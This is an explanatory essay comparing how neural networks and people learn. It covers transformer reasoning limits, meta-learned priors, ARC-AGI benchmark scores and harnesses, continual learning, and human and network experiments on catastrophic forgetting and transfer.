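Artificial data can also help a model learn more from real text. In 2025, Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to ones in its training data. Adding those documents to the data produced up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times more real text would have. In 2026, Lee and colleagues trained a network on patterns from simple simulated grids before training it on language. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. The grids prepared it better than 10 times as much web text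 did, perhaps because the network had to work out a new hidden rule for each sequence. A brain could get a similar head start from innate wiring or from early experience that doesn't involve words.

If a fivefold saving carried over to the largest models, the ratios of 50,000 and 500,000 would fall to about 10,000 and about 100,000. Nobody has shown that it carries over, or that savings from different methods multiply.

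### A better algorithm

An undiscovered algorithm could explain whatever the other explanations can't, so it is easy to give it too much credit. Models learn much more than any person does, which accounts for much of the remaining difference in data. Comparisons where the task and the data are similar give stronger evidence, but their results are mixed. Networks nearly match people on common grammar and match chicks at recognizing an object, but they fail at forming questions and at learning new physical skills in a few hours.

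Byrnes expects the missing algorithm to learn a model of the world and plan with it. EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 already do versions of this, so he and his critic disagree more about how much of the method is still undiscovered than about what kind of method it is. Better hardware alone probably won't settle the question, because Kim and colleagues' fivefold saving in data is their estimate of what their methods would achieve with unlimited computation. A larger saving from the same text would need a better method.

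## Can trained networks do what program inference was meant to explain?

When Byrnes suggested in 2020 that the cortex searches through generative models, he also asked whether a transformer could learn to do the same thing. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* he guessed that GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, already did so approximately. Each of its 96 layers might carry out about one round of messages between competing models, which would explain why GPT-3 seemed to combine concepts much as people do. But he thought this imitation would fall short of a system designed to search through models, and he predicted three weaknesses:

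- Transformers would need far more data to add a new concept to their weights. If the training text contained only one good explanation of a concept, a model probably wouldn't learn to use it, and it would be even less likely to invent it.
- The fixed number of layers would limit how long a transformer could deliberate.
- Transformers would behave strangely on problems unlike their training data. He was less sure of this.

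Byrnes also expected the imitation to be slow. DeepMind's engineers programmed AlphaZero to search through possible moves, and he guessed that a generic network that had learned to do such a search might run it a million times less efficiently. Readers persuaded him that the inefficiency depends on the architecture, and that he shouldn't have described it as a limit on neural networks in general.

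### Deliberating for longer than the layers allow

A transformer writes one token at a time, passing signals through its layers once to choose each token. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it can do at most 96 layers of sequential computation per token.

Some problems need more steps than that. For example, one procedure repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 27, the procedure takes 111 steps to reach 1, and nobody knows a general shortcut for finding the number of steps. If each step took one layer, GPT-3 would run out of layers before reaching 1.

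But the model can write down its intermediate results, such as 82, 41, 124, 62 and 31. Each number it writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass only has to do the next step. After 1,000 tokens, a calculation could have passed through up to 96,000 layers in sequence. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a chain of thought greatly enlarges the set of problems a transformer can solve in principle. If the chain can grow polynomially with the input's length, the set includes every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

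Their proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Since 2024, AI companies have trained models to reason this way by rewarding chains that end in correct answers. This kind of reasoning has a bottleneck because the final result of each pass reaches the first layer of the next only through the chosen token, which carries at most about 16 bits if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens.

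Byrnes was right that a single pass through a network has a fixed limit, but the limit doesn't apply to a model that can write out its reasoning. GPT-3 already used its own output tokens as input, so overcoming the limit didn't require a different kind of machine.

### Learning to combine new words

Program inference was also meant to explain how people combine ideas. Someone who knows what "twice" means and learns a made-up verb, "to dax", immediately knows how to dax twice. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks couldn't explain this unless they merely implemented a system of symbols. In 2023, Brenden Lake, one of BPL's designers, and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that a standard transformer could acquire this ability through practice.

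They first tested 25 people on an invented language, giving them 14 examples to learn from. Some words stood for coloured circles, such as "lug" for blue. Others were instructions. "Lug fep" meant three blue circles, and "lug kiki wif" meant doing "wif" first and then "lug". The word "zup" appeared only by itself, with a yellow circle. A person would therefore have to work out that "zup fep kiki lug" meant one blue circle followed by three yellow ones. People answered 80.7% of the test questions exactly right.

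Lake and Baroni then trained a transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 practice episodes. Each episode had its own randomly generated grammar, so a word that meant "three times" in one could mean a colour in the next. The network received the episode's examples together with a question, and gradient descent adjusted the weights to improve its answer. Memorizing what the words meant would have been useless, so the network could reduce its loss only by getting better at working out meanings from the examples. With its weights fixed, it gave the right answer 82.4% of the time on the test that people had taken.

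The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, but this is less informative because its training answers deliberately included such mistakes. Its limits on two standard tests of language are more revealing. It almost never went wrong when it had to use a known word in a new combination, but it got every answer wrong when the answers were longer than any it had practised or the sentences had more complex structures. A program that repeats something keeps working when the list gets longer. The network had learned the kinds of combination it had practised, rather than the fully general ability that a program would give it.

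### Putting a prior into the starting weights

Lake and Baroni's network learned each new grammar in context, without changing its weights. McCoy and Griffiths used practice to improve in-weight learning instead. They started with a prior that a Bayesian model used for learning formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules, and drew 25,000 languages from it. For each language, the network began with the same starting weights, took some gradient steps on a few strings, and then faced other strings from that language. The training procedure adjusted the starting weights to improve the result of those steps. In symbols, for one gradient step, it looked for the starting weights w₀ that minimize the average of

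L_test(w₀ − η∇L_train(w₀))

where η is the step size.

A network with a single weight, y = w·x, shows how starting weights can encode a prior. Suppose the correct weight is 4 in half of all tasks and 6 in the other half, and the learner sees one example with x = 1. With a step size of 0.5, a learner that starts at 0 moves to 2 or 3, which is 2 or 3 away from the correct weight. A learner that starts at 5 moves to 4.5 or 5.5, only 0.5 away. Both use the same learning rule, but the second learner's starting weight already reflects which tasks are likely.

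McCoy and Griffiths tested their network on 56 formal languages. It learned from small numbers of strings about as well as the Bayesian model did, while a standard network needed many more strings. The Bayesian model took between a minute and seven days to learn a language, and their network took at most about two and a half minutes. They then trained their network on 8.6 million words of English spoken to children. It predicted new text only slightly better than a standard network, so the prior helped much less when the network had a lot of real language to learn from.

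The network learned quickly without searching through programs at the moment of learning, which counts against the idea that rapid learning requires such a search. But researchers wrote the prior, using the kind of primitives that program learners use, so the experiment doesn't show how a child would acquire a prior.

### How Bayesian in-context learning is

Ordinary text is full of lists, dialogues and worked examples that each follow their own pattern, so nobody needs to design practice episodes for a language model. Training on such text may be how these models learn to infer a rule from their input. In the tests on small transformers described earlier, how close the models came to the Bayesian answer depended heavily on the task.

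The variety of training problems matters too. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers to infer a hidden linear formula from examples. With too few formulas in training, the network treated every new problem as if it came from that set, which was good Bayesian inference with too narrow a prior. With tens of thousands of formulas, it could also infer formulas that were not in its training set.

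Full-sized language models are less consistent. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, imagines a few flips at those odds, and updates on them as if they were real. A Bayesian's forecast might go up or down, but on average it should stay at 60%, since imagined flips contain no new information. Fabian Falck and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models, including GPT-3.5, didn't meet this requirement. In-context learning in these models therefore resembles Bayesian inference but doesn't match it exactly.

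### Puzzles with new rules

The experiments so far gave networks practice on closely related problems. François Chollet, an AI researcher, built the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns rules it hasn't seen before. Each puzzle in the original 2019 version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second (filling in every enclosed area, for example) and apply it to a new grid.

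Searching for programs worked better than deep learning at first. The winner of a 2020 contest searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations and solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, while GPT-3 solved none. By November 2026, the *Results* table from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the harder second version.

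Systems small enough to run offline in a contest have also improved. According to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release from the winning team, Yi-Chia Chen's system, which uses open-source AI, scored 91.25% on the second version. The previous year's winner scored 24.03%.

Program search without a neural network still scores well below systems that use one. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that their system, which searches for short programs that fit the examples, scored 13.33% on the second version's public puzzles using only 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. They also report that combining it with the 2025 winner's neural network worked better than using either alone.

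The two approaches have also started to merge. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the main advance of 2025 as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly revises its solution to a puzzle using feedback on its last attempt. The solution can be a program, as in the program learners described earlier, or the weights of a network. Some networks with only 7 million parameters did fairly well this way without pretraining.

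### From half a percent to most of the games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. These are the best scores at each date when ARC Prize ran the models in its standard setup:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at release | 0.50% |
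| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

A news report by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the last score, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in the same setup.

These scores depend partly on how many actions a model took, so they aren't the share of games it finished. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public played the games. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. At the test's launch, the scoring rule divided the baseline by the model's number of actions and squared the result. If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that takes 40 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 200 gets 1%. Taking fewer than 20 can't push the overall score above 100%.

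People don't average 100% either. The baseline leaves out players who never completed the level, and about half of those who did needed more actions than the median. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but an average well below 100% is unsurprising under this scoring rule.

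### Playing without a memory

A model's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects it to the game. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and its brief notes on them, but the harness deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

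ARC Prize now also tests models with a provider adapter, which lets them use their makers' memory features. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with its adapter. That score isn't comparable with the 62.7% or the other scores in the table, because the standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. According to Faisal, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored about 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

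The standard harness is fairer for comparing models with each other. The adapter is in one way fairer for comparing them with people, since human players don't lose their train of thought after each move. ARC Prize reports that with the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. The number of actions shows how much experience of a new game a player needed, so Astra did better than people on this narrow kind of sample efficiency. The measure leaves out everything Astra learned in training, just as it leaves out what a person learned in childhood.

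Memory seems to have mattered more here than how long the model reasoned before each move. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. On the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with no extra reasoning, 17.5% at the low setting and 62.7% at the maximum, so more reasoning didn't always help.

Astra's notes look a lot like program inference. It described the games in its own shorthand, recording objects' positions, the rules it had worked out and the steps it planned to take. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a program for finding its way through a maze, then others for fighting and predicting patrols' movements. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Gradient descent had produced a system that writes models of a new world and tests them. This suggests that programs are a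 good way to represent unfamiliar rules, as Tenenbaum and his colleagues have long argued, and that a learner can use them without starting out with a program search.

### Strange failures

These results give mixed support to Byrnes's prediction about problems unlike the training data. In the spring of 2026, models that could write professional software did very poorly at simple games. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. ARC Prize examined 160 of their attempts and found the same three kinds of error recurring, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The harness accounted for only part of the problem, since newer models did far better with the standard one.

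Some newer models still perform very unevenly. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, a November 2026 model from the company Thinking Machines, at 96.5% on the first set of grid puzzles, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the games. A person who could solve nearly all the grids would probably do much better at the games. *ARC Prize 2025* argues that the reasoning of leading models still depends on how well their training covers the relevant knowledge. Once a new test's format is public, companies can also train models on similar games, so a rising score may partly reflect practice.

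The prediction therefore fits individual models fairly well, but it hasn't identified a kind of problem that transformers can't learn to solve. The ARC-AGI-3 games also have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize points out that the games lack the complexity of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

### Adding concepts to the weights

Byrnes's prediction about new concepts has held up best. It was about a model's weights, and he said in the same essay that transformers could clearly adapt quickly to new text in their input. Success at ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count against the prediction, because the models' weights don't change while they play.

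In a 2024 experiment, Zitong Yang and colleagues continued training a language model with 8 billion parameters on 265 books and articles, about 1.3 million tokens, then asked it questions about them without letting it look anything up. Its accuracy fell from 39.5% to 38.2%. The researchers then had another model write 455 million tokens of varied discussion of the same texts, and training on this discussion raised accuracy to 56.2%. So gradient descent could put the knowledge into the weights, but only with about 350 times as much text as the originals contained.

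He was also sceptical that transformers could invent concepts, and the evidence for this is harder to judge. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines. Such a proof would be hard to explain if transformers could go only a couple of steps beyond what people already say, as Byrnes suggested in 2020. But proving an existing conjecture doesn't necessarily require a new concept. Faisal writes that ARC Prize is designing its next test to measure invention.

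### Can a model learn by imitation to keep learning?

In March 2026, Byrnes gave a stronger argument that language models lack people's capacity for continual learning. By this he means building new knowledge and skills on top of old ones for years, rather than just keeping track of new information.

Byrnes imagines training a transformer to imitate a deep Q network, a kind of program that learns Atari games, as it goes from random moves to expert play over a million steps. The engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. To imitate the Q network well, it would have to keep improving. The Q network improves by changing its weights, but the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only its activations. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would eventually find the Q network's learning algorithm and run it. Byrnes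 doubts that a transformer with fixed weights can run another large learning algorithm for millions of steps, and he doesn't think a chain of thought changes this.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. If a group of human geniuses spent 100 years sealed off from the world, he argues, they would develop new sciences. Language models with fixed weights would have to keep all their new knowledge in their context window. He thinks they would fail, because he doesn't believe a model could understand and build on a textbook of a wildly unfamiliar science that it had only in that window. He accepts that future models might match what the geniuses could do in one minute.

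One reply is that transformers have already learned to imitate learning. In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on records of reinforcement learning agents getting better at simple tasks. It then improved at new tasks of the same type without any change to its weights. Byrnes hesitates to take this result at face value. Even if it is taken that way, the result involves small tasks, and improving at them falls far short of developing a new science.

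Other researchers want to change the weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, describes several methods. Low-rank adaptation trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it might train two thin blocks, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. Together, the thin blocks contain less than 1% as many numbers. This works for small updates but not for large changes in skill. In February 2026, the company Sakana AI presented a network that reads a document and immediately produces such an addition, without the usual training. Google's Titans design has a small memory network that changes its own weights by gradient descent while it runs, particularly when an input is unexpected.

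Byrnes replies that when a system keeps updating its weights, its continual learning comes from the code that does the updating, not from imitation. This is fair, but it limits what his argument can show about the brain. His own examples of real continual learning, the deep Q network and AlphaZero, both learn by gradient descent. His argument gives a reason to think that a model with frozen weights can't replace a learner, but not that the learner needs an undiscovered rule.

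No one has yet shown a language model learning over the long term as people do. Google's HOPE, which combines fast-changing and slow-changing weights, has at most 1.3 billion parameters, and HOPE's lead author told an investor that he doubted it was enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such systems still rely on people to prepare their data. To learn as a person does, a system would have to collect its own data and work out what problem to solve, without overwriting what it already knew.

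### Same ability, different algorithm

Astra's success at learning new games doesn't show that people learn them the same way, because different methods can produce the same result. For example, two programs that alphabetize names produce the same list even if one inserts each name in its place and the other sorts small groups and merges them. To find out whether people learn as Astra does, researchers need evidence about the process, such as the order effects in the number game or brain recordings.

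But if someone claimed that only the merging method could sort a list, the other program would be a counterexample. Trained networks are similar evidence against the claim that learning new rules from a few examples requires a learning algorithm other than gradient descent. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that such learning requires programs, since a network may learn to use programs, and Astra openly writes them. They are not yet evidence against claims about abilities that no network has matched, such as building up a new field of knowledge over many years.

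## Do people forget and transfer skills as networks do?

Someone could tell the two programs for alphabetizing names apart by counting their comparisons. Given 1,000 names already in order, a program that inserts each name in its place can use only 999 comparisons, while one that merges sorted groups needs about 5,000. Psychologists can compare learners in a similar way. Two learners may be equally good at a task but differ in what they forget when they learn another, or in how much an old skill helps with a new one.

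### Two tasks and one shared weight

Learning something new can erase something a neural network learned earlier. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this weakness, known as catastrophic interference, in 1989.

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its input is always 1, so its output is w. Task A requires an output of 1 and task B an output of −1. Training on A moves w to 1. Training on B then moves it to −1, which is wrong for A. Alternating between the tasks wouldn't help, because no single value of w suits both.

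Suppose each task also has its own weight, used only during that task. The output is w + a in task A and w + b in task B. All three weights start at zero, and gradient descent splits each correction equally between the two weights in use.

| Training | w | a | b | Output in A (target 1) | Output in B (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, then B | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
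| A and B alternately | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) measures forgetting as the rise in the first task's loss during training on the second. Here that loss rises from 0 to 0.28. The network can do both tasks, but it finds weights that work for both only if training mixes the tasks (interleaved training). Finishing one task before starting the next (blocked training) makes the network worse at the first.

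People can learn Spanish after French and still speak French. If learning something new never interferes with what people already know, that would be a reason to think they don't learn by gradient descent.

### Trees in two gardens

In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) gave people and networks the same pair of tasks. About 200 adults saw pictures of trees and decided whether to plant each one in a north or a south garden. A tree's growth depended on how leafy it was in one garden and on how branchy it was in the other. Participants had to work this out from the points they won or lost.

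Everyone had 200 training trials in each garden. One group did all 200 in one garden before moving to the other. A second group switched gardens every 20 trials, a third switched every 2, and a fourth switched at random. All four groups then took the same test, with new trees, random switching and no feedback.

The group with the longest blocks did better on the test than the random group, by about half a standard deviation, even though the test resembled the random group's training. The long-block group was also better on trials where the garden had just changed, although it had practised only one such change.

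After interleaved training, people were more likely to use a single compromise rule for both gardens, such as planting any tree with plenty of leaves and branches overall. The trees had five levels of leafiness and five of branchiness, and such a rule gives the right answer for about 80% of the trees whose relevant feature isn't at the middle level.

A standard image network did the opposite. It learned both tasks almost perfectly with interleaved training, but with blocked training its performance on the first task fell to chance once it had learned the second.

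Prior knowledge explains part of this difference. In a further experiment, people arranged the trees on a screen by similarity before training. Those who already organized them by leafiness and branchiness gained more from blocked training. Flesch and colleagues then trained a network to reconstruct pictures of trees, without any gardens, and used what it had learned as the starting point for the main task. This network forgot less, but still forgot a lot. It also needed 10,000 trials per garden, 50 times as many as the people, who had seen trees all their lives.

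Blocked practice doesn't always help people. Studies of badminton serves and mathematics have found that mixed practice works better, and *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found the same in general. When Flesch and colleagues changed the rules so that growth depended on a combination of leafiness and branchiness, the four groups did equally well on the test.

*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2023) later reproduced the human results using gradient descent with two additions. The first is that the units representing the garden are "sluggish", so part of the previous trial's signal lingers. This does no harm during a long block, but when the gardens keep changing it blurs them together, which pushes the network towards one rule for both. The second is a Hebbian step after each step of gradient descent,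 which strengthens connections between units that are active together. This links each garden more firmly to the hidden units that carry the relevant feature. The two tasks then use different units, so learning one no longer damages the other.

### Lumpers and splitters

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, found that people forget much more like networks than the tree experiment suggests. In task A, their 305 participants learned where six imaginary plants grew on a ring-shaped map in summer and in winter. The angle from the summer location to the winter one was the same for every plant, for example 120° clockwise. In task B, participants learned six new plants. The angle was the same as in task A for one group (Same), 30° different for another (Near) and 180° different for a third (Far). Finally, everyone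 went back to the first six plants, without feedback on the winter locations.

Each participant had a matching network, which was given the same plants in the same order. The networks had two layers of weights and learned by gradient descent.

People and networks both found task B easiest at first when the angle was the same, a little harder in the Near group and hardest in the Far group. But when the networks returned to the first plants, those in the Near group wrongly used the new angle, while those in the Far group went back to the old one. People in the Near group were also more likely than those in the Far group to use the wrong angle.

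The geometry of the task explains why the Far networks forgot nothing. A network's answer for a plant has four coordinates, two for each season. If a plant's summer location is (1, 0) and the angle is 90°, its winter location is (0, 1) and the full answer is (1, 0, 0, 1). Adding 180° to the angle changes the answer to (1, 0, 0, −1). Multiplying the two answers number by number and adding the results gives 0, so they are at right angles. Adding 30° instead gives a sum of 1.87, close to the maximum of 2. The Near networks therefore reused and altered the activity patterns they had learned for task A, whereas the Far networks built new ones.

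People in the Near group didn't all behave alike. Holton and colleagues called the 47.5% who used the new angle on the old plants lumpers, and the rest splitters. They could produce both types by changing the size of a network's starting weights. With small starting weights, a network has to build its internal patterns during training, and they come to reflect the angle that the plants share. Researchers call this rich learning. Large random weights already give each plant a distinct pattern, so the network can learn without changing much, which is lazy learning. These are average errors in degrees, where guessing would give 90°:

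| Measure | Lumpers | Rich networks | Splitters | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in error on first meeting the new plants | 11 | 31 | 38 | 77 |
| Winter location of a plant whose winter answer they never saw | 34 | 11 | 56 | 74 |
| Summer locations, which have to be memorized | 72 | 64 | 59 | 56 |

Lumpers were better than splitters at applying the angle and worse at memorizing individual plants, and rich networks differed from lazy ones in the same way. The sizes of the errors match less well. On the untaught plant, lazy networks were close to guessing, while splitters had clearly learned something about the angle. The brain has no known counterpart to the change in starting weights that made networks rich or lazy.

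Lumpers may not have forgotten anything. Nobody told participants that the task had changed, so someone who noticed a new angle could reasonably conclude that all the plants now followed it, and the retest gave them no feedback to correct this. But lumpers were worse than splitters at remembering which plants they had seen first (75.5% correct, against 90.2%), which suggests that they had merged the two sets in memory. The experiment can't fully determine whether they forgot what they had learned or changed their beliefs about it.

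### Learning in context first

In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) try to explain why people learn some tasks better when practice is grouped in blocks and others when it is mixed. Many psychologists attribute this to two separate systems, one that tests explicit rules and one that slowly forms habits. Russin and colleagues argue that one network can behave in both ways if it can do both in-context and in-weight learning.

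The two kinds of learning interact through errors. Suppose the target is 1. If the network predicts about 0.95 from its current input, the error is about 0.05, and gradient descent changes the weights only about a twentieth as much as it would for an error of 1. Successful in-context learning therefore leaves old knowledge in the weights mostly intact. When in-context learning fails, the errors are large, the weights change a lot, and blocked training causes interference.

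They tested this on a task based on a 2016 experiment by Sharon Noh and colleagues, in which people sorted items into two categories. People learned better seeing one category at a time when a single feature decided the category, but better with the categories mixed when it depended on two features together. A network with only in-weight learning did better in both cases when the categories were mixed.

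Russin and colleagues then trained a transformer on 12,000 practice tasks, all with single-feature rules and blocked examples. Afterwards it could learn a new single-feature rule in context from 32 examples, and it did better when the examples came in blocks. When they also let its weights change, it showed both human effects.

The same account applies to combining ideas. In another experiment, people learned the positions of coloured animals on a five-by-five grid. The colour determined the column and the animal determined the row, or the other way round. People saw only one full row and one full column, or 9 of the 25 combinations. Someone who has seen a blue elephant and a red alligator can work out where the blue alligator belongs. After blocked training, 47 of 58 people could place the combinations they hadn't seen, compared with 36 of 60 after mixed training.

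A network with only in-weight learning memorized the nine examples and failed on the rest. After practice on similar grids, the transformer could place the missing animals, and it did better when the examples were presented in blocks. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also did better with blocks, without training on this task. None of these networks has a separate symbolic system, though they may have learned during training to do something equivalent to applying symbolic rules.

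The account also explains why people learn more slowly, but sometimes remember better later, when they hold more information in mind while learning. When Russin and colleagues made it harder for their network to attend to earlier examples, it made more errors, changed its weights more, and did better on a later test without the examples.

However, the network learned better from blocks because its practice tasks came in blocks, which Russin and colleagues confirmed by varying the tasks. They don't know why the language models also learn better from blocks, or whether people do so because of experience or the structure of the brain. The account also fits the tree experiment imperfectly. It predicts that mixing should help when a rule combines two features, but Flesch and colleagues found no such advantage, and people's errors suggested that blocks still helped them avoid confusing the gardens.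 It also doesn't explain why blocked training harms people only modestly on tasks where it makes the network forget almost everything.

### A fast hippocampus and a slow cortex

That last problem led James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly to propose in 1995 that the brain has complementary learning systems. In their theory, the hippocampus stores each experience quickly, and the cortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common.

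The hippocampus can learn quickly because its memories overlap very little. If each memory uses a random 20 of 1,000 neurons, two memories share 0.4 neurons on average. If each uses 500, they share 250, and changing one is likely to disturb the other. But overlap also allows a learner to generalize, so the theory assigns generalization to the cortex.

The hippocampus then replays old experiences among new ones. In the three-weight example, replaying task A during training on B would turn blocked training into interleaved training, and the cortex would reach the weights in the table's last row. *A complementary systems account of word learning* applies the idea to vocabulary. A person can learn a new word in one sitting, but a network that had to learn it that quickly would overwrite other words.

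The effects of hippocampal damage support this division, since it impairs some kinds of one-trial learning and affects recent memories more than old ones. But *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* argues that there isn't enough evidence for one fast system and one slow one. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* notes that the cortex can store new memories rapidly if they fit what it already knows. People can also learn the structure behind their experiences within minutes. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* suggests that the hippocampus may contain both a system that separates experiences and one that combines them.

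Complementary learning systems are a better explanation than Russin's of how people keep skills for years. But they don't explain why blocked training was better than mixed training in the gardens, because even perfect replay would only make blocked training as good as mixed. Replay also failed to turn Holton and colleagues' networks into splitters, though replay may need more time than their 35-minute experiment allowed.

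The theory competes with Russin's explanation but is compatible with gradient descent. Part of the argument for a slow learning rule in the cortex is that networks trained by gradient descent need new examples interleaved with old ones. The hippocampus could use a quite different rule, such as behavioural timescale plasticity.

### Different rules, the same curves

These experiments rule out one simple model of an adult learner, a network that starts from random weights, learns only by small weight changes and has no other memory. They don't rule out gradient descent, because networks that learned by gradient descent behaved more like people when they had pretraining, sluggish units, different starting weights or practice at learning in context.

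Networks that learn without backpropagation can also forget as people do. *A Backpropagation-Free Feedback-Hebbian Network for Continual Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes a network that suppresses an old association after learning a new one, but keeps both when training alternates between them. *A model of human motor sequence learning explains facilitation and interference effects* uses a network with spike-timing-dependent plasticity to show how task similarity and the training schedule together determine whether one skill helps or harms another.

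The three-weight network shows why this happens. Suppose a rule ignores the size of the error and changes each active weight by 0.01 in whichever direction reduces the error. Training on A would still bring w and a to 0.5, and training on B would still bring w to −0.25 and b to −0.75. The amount of forgetting is the same as with gradient descent because it depends on which weights the tasks share. Gradient descent slows down as it approaches the target and this rule doesn't, but the learning curves could also look alike if this rule's steps shrank with practice.

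A learner's expectations can also affect how it learns and forgets. *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (2023) explains some human effects of blocking, or training on one situation at a time, with a network that infers which situation it is in and is built on the assumption that situations last. How much the network benefits from blocking depends on how well that assumption matches the training schedule. Prospective configuration also reduces interference, by letting neural activity settle before the weights change.

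Small differences in forgetting may still be informative. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), people and networks learned a rule with exceptions, and both did better on the exceptions if simple examples came first. The networks, but not the people, then did slightly worse on items that followed the rule, perhaps because they forget more. To test whether the learning rule causes this difference, researchers would have to give networks with different learning rules the same starting weights, memory and lessons, and find a schedule on which their predictions differ.
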